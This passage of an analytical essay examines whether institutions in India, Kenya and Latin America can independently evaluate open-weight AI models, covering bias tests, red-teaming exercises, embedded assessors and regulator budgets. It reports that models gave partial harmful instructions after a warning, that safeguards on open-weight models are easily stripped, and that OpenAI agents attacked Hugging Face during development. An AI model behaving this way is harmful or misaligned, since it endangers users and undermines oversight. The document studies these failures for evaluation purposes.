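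African researchers have worried about losing access to models as well as chips. The Brookings essay discusses a US rule of January 2025 that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, with exceptions for 18 allies, none of them in Africa. The US government announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. The rule did not cover published weights, so it would not have stopped anyone from downloading an open-weight model.

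### A bias test for seven Indian languages

BBQ is an American test of social bias. It gives a model a short story about two people and asks a question that invites a stereotype. Some stories leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". The test covers race, religion and disability, among other things, but not caste.

Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, adapted it for India. They work at IIT Bombay, one of the country's leading engineering universities, and went about it in five steps:

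1. They asked people across India to describe stereotypes they had come across, and received 241 responses. They kept those that at least three people mentioned, added others from earlier studies, and looked for news or research to support each one. This left 307.
2. They went through the American question templates, dropped 16, adjusted 20 and kept 164 unchanged. They then wrote 139 new ones, including 25 about caste.
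3. Two annotators who knew Indian society checked every new template.
4. They turned the templates into 49,108 English examples and used software to translate these into Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Assamese. The software then translated each example back into English. If the meaning had drifted too far, an annotator who knew the language corrected it.
5. They ran the test mainly on five small open-weight models. For each question, they calculated how probable the model found each of the three answers and counted the most probable one as its choice.

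Much of the work depended on knowledge that Indians take for granted. Some examples never mention caste but give the characters surnames such as Agarwal and Goyal, which Indian readers associate with a trading caste. Someone translating such an example abroad could get every word right and still miss the reference to caste.

One of their measures uses only the stories with missing information:

bias score = (stereotyped answers − answers that go against the stereotype) ÷ number of questions

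The score for Google's Gemma rose from 0.025 in English to 0.15 in Bengali. The Indian model Sarvam scored between 0 and 0.04 on every category of the American test, so someone who had used only that test would have thought the model nearly free of bias. On the Indian version, also in English, Sarvam scored 0.28 for nationality.

Tomar and colleagues suggest that Sarvam may have seen the American test during training. It may instead have picked answers at random, since it did badly on the questions generally. A model that does this also scores zero, because its errors in the two directions cancel out.

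The team could have run a similar test without the weights by asking each model to choose an answer and reading the reply. But their scoring method needs the probability of an answer that the user supplies, which many hosted services don't return. Testing each model once in all eight languages also takes about 1.2 million calculations, so it made sense for the team to run the models themselves.

Dias uses this project to show how long adaptation takes, but neither she nor the team reports the hours or the cost. She also wrongly writes that the team used a language model as a judge. The mistake is minor, but it is a reason to be cautious about the cases that only her brief describes.

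### An Indian ministry with one chip

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its own evaluation, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), with six tests it built on Inspect, AISI's free toolkit. One test concerns Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, the mobile payment system. A model should refuse to write a fake payment alert but should explain how to register for the service. Refusing both requests would deny people information they are entitled to.

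The ministry tested five open-weight models on a single A100. The models had between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and all were compressed to 4 bits. None was a recent frontier release, which may be why this work had not appeared among the evaluations of major models. Still, it shows that a government body in a lower-income country can download and run several models and publish its findings.

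The results are weak evidence because most of the tests gave each model only five questions. Gemma 2 27B and Sarvam-M answered all five identity and payment questions correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 14B answered one. A gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and the ministry made five such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance. All the models refused all five harmful requests in the multilingual safety test, but five refusals out of five are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 48%.

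Other details suggest inexperience. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% on general knowledge in English and 60% in Gujarati, although models of its kind normally do best in English. An experienced evaluator would check the scoring program before publishing such a result. The model also judged the answers about Indian culture, including its own. The two best models both score 80% on the overall index in the summary, but 83.1% and 76.6% in the results table.

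The ministry calls this a pilot and advises readers not to treat the numbers as definitive. It had more than 825 questions ready. If each answer took ten seconds, running all five models on those questions would take about eleven and a half hours on the same chip, so a lack of compute can't explain why the test was so small.

The tests would have worked through hosted access, but using downloaded models let the ministry avoid per-token fees and let anyone with a similar chip repeat the work on the same files.

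### Kenya in the international joint tests

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's second joint test, which covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. A full set for one language had 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

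The institutes translated the prompts or checked machine translations. Singapore's institute then ran both models in all ten languages and sent out the answers with scoring instructions. Each institute read the answers in the languages it knew. The report credits four Kenyan contributors. If they received the full Kiswahili set, they had 1,398 answers to read, which would take about 47 hours at two minutes per answer.

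Singapore used a language model as a judge, but a reader's verdict counted over the model's when the two disagreed. Vij and colleagues found that safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English. In Kiswahili and several other languages, a model sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. A program that looks for warnings could easily count such an answer as a refusal. The models also produced more invented or meaningless text in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The figures come from a single run, and most languages had few readers.

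Kenya did more in the third joint test, on AI agents. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan staff wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, along with simulated tools for the agents to use. Singapore again ran the main tests of fraud and leaks of private information, this time on one open-weight model and one closed model. France and South Korea ran their own variations.

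*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documents for all three joint tests and finds no record of Kenya running a model. It classes Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", in which local staff contribute data, labour or tasks to a test that others control. This label seems somewhat harsh, because the Kenyan staff are named as co-authors and progressed from annotating answers in one test to writing tasks in the next. But nobody has reported whether they could now lead a test.

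Adan and colleagues also found that the institutes leading each joint test ran the models. A similar division of labour applied to the network's other members, most of which are from rich countries. Kenya's limited role may therefore be due as much to how the network organises its tests as to a lack of resources.

Open weights could let Kenya's institute repeat the Kiswahili test on Gemma 2 27B, one of the two models tested, without asking Singapore or Google. The prompts from the second test are public, and the Indian ministry ran the same model on a single chip. The institute could also repeat the test on a version that a Kenyan company had fine-tuned.

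### Data law and a copy of the model

The Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence (AICE) Africa, a research organisation based in Kenya, has faced legal restrictions on data. Checking whether a model is safe for local people can require data about them. Kenya's Data Protection Act sets strict conditions for using such data, and other countries in the region require some data to stay within their borders.

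Dias reports that AICE Africa therefore had to use two expensive techniques. The first is federated learning, which leaves the data where they are. Usually, each place that holds data receives a copy of the model, trains it there and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. The second is blockchain cryptography, which secures records that several parties share. She argues that removing names and other identifying details could protect people equally well for a fraction of the cost. A privacy regulator might disagree, because people can sometimes be identified from the remaining data.

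The brief gives no staff numbers, budget, model or result for this case, and its acknowledgements list people from AICE Africa among the contributors. Still, the case suggests a use for open weights besides fine-tuning or studying a model's internals. An evaluator with the weights can run the model where the data are, instead of sending every private record in the test to someone else's computer, often in another country, as hosted access requires. This takes suitable chips on site, which many clinics and government offices don't have.

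### Tests that communities help to design

Somos Civic Lab is developing a form of red teaming for Latin America. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Under the plan, policymakers and people affected by AI systems first learn how the technology works, then discuss together what could go wrong. Finally, the organisers invite the companies that develop or deploy the systems to improve them.

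Dias describes no completed test, so the case shows only an intention. Participants would need only to talk to a model, which hosted access would allow. The last part is the most uncertain, because a company can decline the invitation. But if the model is open-weight, a local company that has built a service on it can add filters or change the model's instructions, even if the original developer never replies.

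Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, has got further. It brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities to write prompts about hate speech and sex-related crimes. They adapted templates from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI safety tests, and added their own. The project produced about a thousand human-reviewed prompts and a list of ways the original framework did not suit India. Others can use the resulting test on any model, open or closed.

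*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares what two closed models write in English and in Swahili, using a language model to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing. The judge agreed with a native speaker 95% of the time, though this figure is rough because there was only one annotator. In one disagreement, the English answer described someone as "still learning", while the Swahili answer said "ni utoto tu", meaning "it is just childishness". The judge rated these as similar, but the native speaker found the Swahili much harsher. The researchers used the models through the developers' services, and open weights would have added little.

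### Local knowledge and outside help

The table uses the same five levels of evaluation as before.

| Case | Reported staff | Model | Level | Weights needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomar and colleagues | Three researchers, plus annotators for seven languages | Five small open-weight models | 3 | No, but they made scoring easier |
| *Inspect India Evals* | Not reported | Five open-weight models | 3 | No |
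| Kenya, second joint test | Four contributors | Two open-weight models | 2 | No |
| Kenya, third joint test | Four contributors | One open-weight, one closed | 2 | No |
| AICE Africa | Not reported | Not reported | Unclear | Probably |
| Somos Civic Lab | Not reported | None yet | 2, planned | No |
| Tattle | A group of Hindi speakers | None reported | 2 | No |
| *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* | One native annotator | Two closed models | 2 | No |

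In most of these cases, the institutions contributed local knowledge that a well-funded laboratory abroad would have had trouble supplying. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't good enough and that prompts need adapting to each culture. Local knowledge gives small institutions an advantage that more computing power can't easily replace. The Brookings essay suggests offering this expertise to developers who lack it, since they might grant access to a closed model in return. Institutions don't need to negotiate for access when a model's weights are open.

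Local languages can also make testing more expensive. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who use AI in less common languages pay more for the same amount of useful output. One reason is that models often split such text into more tokens. Prices are usually in dollars, so a fall in the local currency can raise the bill partway through a project.

Outsiders supplied much of the rest, often without being formal partners. The Indian researchers started from an American test and models that several companies had published, and the ministry used a British toolkit. Neither had to ask permission. Kenya did have partners, who ran the models. The IIT Bombay group, which did the most thorough independent work, also had the strongest technical background, as the product model of scrutiny would predict.

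None of these groups fine-tuned a model to find its worst behaviour or studied its internals. They mostly asked about bias, fraud, local knowledge and harmful requests, which level 2 or 3 can cover. A health ministry choosing a chatbot may need little more than that, but it would still have to rely on somebody else to evaluate dangerous abilities in a frontier model.

Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa between November 2022 and December 2025. Where African teams designed the tests but others controlled the computing power, funding or model access, the teams never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the definitions, because the framework counts a team as independent only if it can run and continue its tests without the provider's approval. The result still helps in judging what open weights contribute. With open weights, a team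 no longer depends on the developer for access to the model, but it may still depend on a cloud company for chips and a donor for salaries.

We know about all of these cases because someone documented them. Adan and colleagues selected their twelve from more than 200 candidate sources and needed enough written detail to classify each one. Dias's examples come partly from organisations that advised her. Projects that failed early, or whose staff left before writing anything up, are missing from both. The cases are therefore good evidence that certain kinds of testing are possible, but poor evidence of how often an institution that tries will succeed. None of the accounts gives a budget or the total staff time, so a ministry could not use them to estimate the resources needed for its first evaluation.

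## What the capacity gap does to the safety argument for open release

The groups in India, Kenya and Latin America left testing for the worst behaviour of frontier models to better-equipped evaluators. How much this damages the safety argument for open release depends on what its defenders claim. The strongest claim is that everyone can check a published model. A weaker one is that enough capable outsiders check it and others benefit from what they find. The weakest is that the option to check has value even if people rarely use it.

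### Everyone can check

This claim fails because access to a model's weights doesn't give an institution the ability to test it. A labour ministry can question a model without the weights, but it lacks the staff for fine-tuning, which does require them. The ministry can't do that kind of test, so it can't be counted towards the next premise, that enough outsiders do test.

Permission to evaluate a model doesn't make it safer unless someone with the skills to evaluate it does so, just as letting anyone check a bridge's load calculations doesn't make the bridge safer unless an engineer checks them. So it wouldn't help a defender of open release to answer that anyone "can" evaluate the model only in the sense that nobody forbids it.

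The claim is closer to the truth for the small models that many clinics and offices will use. But the Indian ministry's five-question tests show that even these models are much easier to run than to evaluate.

### Specialists check and others benefit

At the testing stage, the safety argument for open release needs only a few capable evaluators, such as the American and British institutes. They test the strongest open-weight models within weeks of release, but not most others. The capacity gap causes problems later, when someone has to act on the findings.

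Suppose specialists have a 90% chance of finding a serious flaw and an 80% chance of publishing it. A ministry has a 30% chance of hearing about it, the result has a 50% chance of applying to the ministry's language and use, and the ministry has a 50% chance of acting in time. The chance that the ministry is protected is then:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.4%

Perfect detection would raise this only to 6%, while a 90% chance of the ministry hearing about the flaw would raise it to 16.2%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better specialists alone may do little for institutions that never see their results.

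Medicines regulators deal with a similar problem through reliance. An AI version could work like this:

1. A safety institute tests one version of a model. It publishes the results, the settings, the languages and risks it did not cover, and a checksum, which is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them.
2. A regulator asks a bank for the checksum of the copy it runs.
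3. If the codes match, the regulator accepts the institute's findings on dangerous abilities.
4. The regulator runs a short test in the local language, on the tasks the bank uses the model for.
5. It decides by a fixed date and sends its own results back to the institute.

Comparing checksums takes almost no skill, but it works only with open weights, because customers of a closed developer have no file to check. The local test can be small. If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, the regulator can be 95% confident that it answers fewer than about 1% of similar requests. At K3.1 Pro's hosted prices, running the test would cost about $7, and reading the answers at two minutes each would take ten hours.

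The match fails as soon as somebody fine-tunes the model. Tse and colleagues warn that even training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. The regulator would then have to ask whoever fine-tuned it to rerun the institute's tests.

A regulator that relies on an institute must also trust its choice of which models to evaluate. CAISI's choices follow American policy, which reportedly exempts American open-weight models from review, so a regulator should not rely on CAISI alone.

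### The option to check

An option that nobody is using today can still be valuable:

value of the option = chance that someone needs to check × chance that someone can × harm avoided

The capacity gap lowers the second factor, but a small institution with a serious problem might still find a consultant or a foreign university to help. Open weights also make it possible to test a model years later. If a clinic's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a patient in 2026 and the case reaches court in 2029, an expert could run the same model again, provided the clinic used an open-weight model and recorded the version, settings and conversation. The developer of a closed model might have retired it by then, and the court would need the company's help.

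Developers may also be more careful about their claims when others can check them. Z.ai knew that anyone could test its coding claims, and CAISI did. But developers have this reason to be careful only when somebody is likely to test the claim. If nobody with the money to test a model speaks Wolof, its developer can call it safe in Wolof with little risk of being contradicted.

The capacity gap weakens this version of the argument the least, but this version also establishes the least. It supports the claim that open weights have some safety benefit, but it doesn't show that the benefit exceeds the harm, because anyone who can download the weights to check a model can also use them to remove its safeguards.

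### Why stripping a model is easier than evaluating it

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that removing a model's safeguards takes little expertise or money. They count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards deliberately removed. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

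An attacker needs only one method that works and usually finds out at once whether it worked, while an evaluator who wants to call a model safe has to consider every method an attacker might try, including some that nobody has invented yet. The attack also needs to succeed only once because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one person can modify a model and pass it on to many users, who don't need to know how to fine-tune. An evaluation report is just as easy to copy, but its readers have to understand it, and it may not apply to the version of the model they use.

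An evaluator who finds a flaw in an open-weight model must then decide whether to publish it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what outside assessors find before they publish. That makes sense for a closed model, because the company can change the only copy. When an open-weight developer issues a correction, existing copies remain unchanged, and attackers can use a detailed report to work out which ones to look for. If the evaluator doesn't publish, users get no warning. An institution with no technical staff will probably be among the last to install the correction.

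This objection is weaker for some models than for others. Someone who downloads a copy of Kimi K3 with its refusals removed still needs a very expensive machine, or a host willing to run it. Removing refusals also doesn't add knowledge the model lacked. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already get. The asymmetry matters most when an open-weight model is the first to offer a dangerous ability.

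### What defenders of open release can reply

Open and closed models are roughly equal for an institution that can only ask questions and read answers. Defenders of open release can fairly say that such an institution can't evaluate closed models independently either, but that doesn't make open models safer, and the developer of a closed model can at least withdraw a faulty version.

Supporters of open release can also point out that small institutions can use a version of the model that doesn't change, choose who hosts it, and be less bound by the developer's terms of service.

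The most hopeful reply is that skills grow through use, so access to open weights may help institutions build the capacity they need to evaluate models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and one of their two examples is by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026, and practice on open weights plausibly helped Goodfire qualify. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The success of a company worth that much is little evidence that a regulator starting from nothing could do the same.

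The Chinese steel plants are a better guide. New machines gave them a lasting advantage only when combined with training. If evaluation is similar, downloading models builds lasting skill mainly when someone teaches people to use them. Beginners can also learn on small or old models, so the learning argument supports publishing some weights but gives much less reason to publish the newest and most dangerous ones.

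### Assessors inside closed laboratories

Developers of closed models have recently started offering a few outsiders deeper access than downloading open weights provides. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory.

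| Developer and assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
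| OpenAI and METR | Versions and records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

This access covers things that weights can't show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A downloaded model is also finished, so someone with Kimi K3's weights can't see how earlier versions behaved during training or whether Moonshot was monitoring them.

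The public learns less than the assessors do. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and describe how the redactions affected them, but a ministry reading the report would still have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

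OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI declines. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

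Low-capacity institutions have little chance of joining. Anthropic requires expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how tests go wrong. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team. It covers Transluce's computing costs for the pilot, but Transluce accepts no payment and has to fund salaries from elsewhere. Apollo Research is committing 24 person-months, a full year's work for both data scientists at a small telecommunications regulator. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture and is talking to Hugging Face. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a regulator or civil society group from a poorer country.

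Both companies have practical reasons to keep the numbers small. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators take up staff time and that anyone with deep access could leak secrets. They also discuss structured access, which lets an evaluator use some tools over the internet to study a model's internals without receiving the weights. This might suit a small institution better than working in the developer's office. Kenya's institute, for example, could send Kiswahili prompts to a closed model with its filters off. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term, so regulators could still ask for this kind of access.

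EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded assessments are hard to repeat because other researchers can't get the same access. Anyone with enough chips can repeat the public tests that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2.

### What each proposal would supply

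Several proposals could narrow the capacity gap, and each supplies something different.

| Proposal | What it supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grants | Chips | People who can design a test |
| Shared testing centres | Specialists and chips | Staff at home who can use the results |
| Training posts | Skills | Salaries that keep people afterwards |
| Reliance on other institutes | A finished evaluation | Tests of the local language and use |
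| Legal protection for good-faith testing | Freedom to test and publish | Skills, chips and money |
| Evaluation duties on publishers | Evidence at the publisher's expense | Independence, and the power to enforce the duty abroad |

Compute grants may be more popular than they deserve to be because donors can easily count chips. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that too much European money goes to computing and model training and too little to preparing society for the risks. It also reports fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy for an advanced AI engineer. If the European Union can't fill such posts, a ministry in a poorer country could easily end up with chips that nobody uses well.

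Training staff costs less than it seems, even if some later leave. If a six-month placement at a foreign institute costs $20,000 and a third of trained staff quit each year, they stay three years on average, and the placement costs about $6,700 per year of work. Two weeks on the 32 chips that can run Kimi K3 cost over three times that yearly amount.

A shared centre can also train its members if it gives them real work. The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe's safety institutes to commission evaluations from European firms and publish testing frameworks that others can use. A centre in East Africa or Latin America could do the same with local universities. Kenya's experience in the joint tests suggests that members should get to run some of the tests themselves, as well as write prompts and mark answers.

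Legal protection costs little and would help a university that fears a lawsuit over something it has found, but it wouldn't help a regulator that has no one to evaluate models.

A duty on publishers is the only proposal in the table that is sure to produce evidence while the developer can still withhold the weights. It also shifts the cost to the developer, who knows the model best. But a small country can't easily enforce the duty against a company in Beijing or San Francisco, and the company would be assessing its own model unless someone independent checked the results.

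### Subsidies, conditions and capacity transfer

Hedlin argues that banning open-weight models would leave the field to China. He wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars, to be paid only when developers deliver open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety. His case hardly depends on regulators in poorer countries checking the models, since the models should already be safer when they reach them. Those regulators would still depend on American officials to choose the right safety standards, including for languages the officials don't speak.

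Özcan and colleagues want release to depend on evidence of safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They object that it now depends solely on the developer's judgement. Their paper *Beyond the Binary* argues that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety where nobody can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. This makes the capacity gap a reason for caution about release.

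The Centre for Future Generations suggests limiting downloads of the most capable models to researchers with suitable credentials, as some medical databases do. This could hurt low-capacity institutions. A digital rights group with one volunteer programmer might not qualify, and it would then lose the fixed copy that open release gives it. Conditional release would serve such groups better if developers had to publish their safety evidence alongside the weights.

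Supporters of open release can also support compulsory tests. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

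Writers on Africa and other poorer regions put more weight on who keeps the skills and machines afterwards. Tsado and Lee want chips installed in Africa partly for this reason. A ministry that receives excellent monthly reports from London still depends on London by Adan and colleagues' standard of independence.

Relying on another institution's evaluations gives a ministry a usable answer this year, but it can conflict with capacity transfer because it may remove the pressure to hire anyone. East Africa's medicines regulators reduce this conflict by sending less experienced inspectors out with experienced ones. An AI safety institute could similarly add someone to each evaluation team from a regulator that relies on its reports.

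### A regulator with $200,000 a year

A hypothetical communications regulator in a lower-income country has strong legal powers but no technical staff. It has $200,000 a year to check the fine-tuned copies of Qwen that local banks and clinics use.

Under the product model of scrutiny, it would be making a mistake if it spent everything on chips. The money would cover nine two-week rentals of a cluster big enough for Kimi K3. The regulator in the earlier example scored 0.05 for skills and 0.5 for compute, and its scrutiny with open weights was 0.018. Unlimited chips could at most double that, to 0.036. Raising its skills score to 0.15, which is still low, would triple it to 0.054.

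A better budget might look like this, with assumed figures for the salaries, the placement and the regional centre:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two evaluators at $50,000 each | $100,000 |
| Six-month placement abroad for one of them | $20,000 |
| 2,000 hours of work by local lawyers, nurses and translators at $15 | $30,000 |
| Share of a regional testing centre | $25,000 |
| Two fortnights on eight H100 chips | $10,752 |
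| 100 hosted runs of a 2,000-prompt test at $44 | $4,400 |
| Reserve | $9,848 |

After writing and checking 2,000 questions, the local experts would have time to read about 50,000 answers, a quarter of what the hosted runs would produce.

The regulator's legal powers cost very little to use. It can require all banks and clinics to register which model they run, who fine-tuned it and what tests it has passed in local languages, though it can't make Alibaba submit a dossier. It can also charge for checking the answers. If 20 banks paid $3,000 each, half of what Burundi's medicines regulator charges for a factory inspection abroad, the fees would pay for a third evaluator.

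The regulator should rely on reports from foreign institutes, preferably in more than one country, to assess dangerous abilities in frontier models. It should wait until the first evaluator returns from the placement before doing its own fine-tuning. The team could then use the eight rented H100s to look for the worst behaviour of the small models its clinics use.

This plan would suit a civil society group less well, because such a group can't demand a register or charge fees. It would gain more from legal protection and a university partnership. The regulator's main risk is that the evaluator it trained abroad takes a better-paid job the following year. The regulator should have that person teach the second evaluator before it spends placement money on anyone else.
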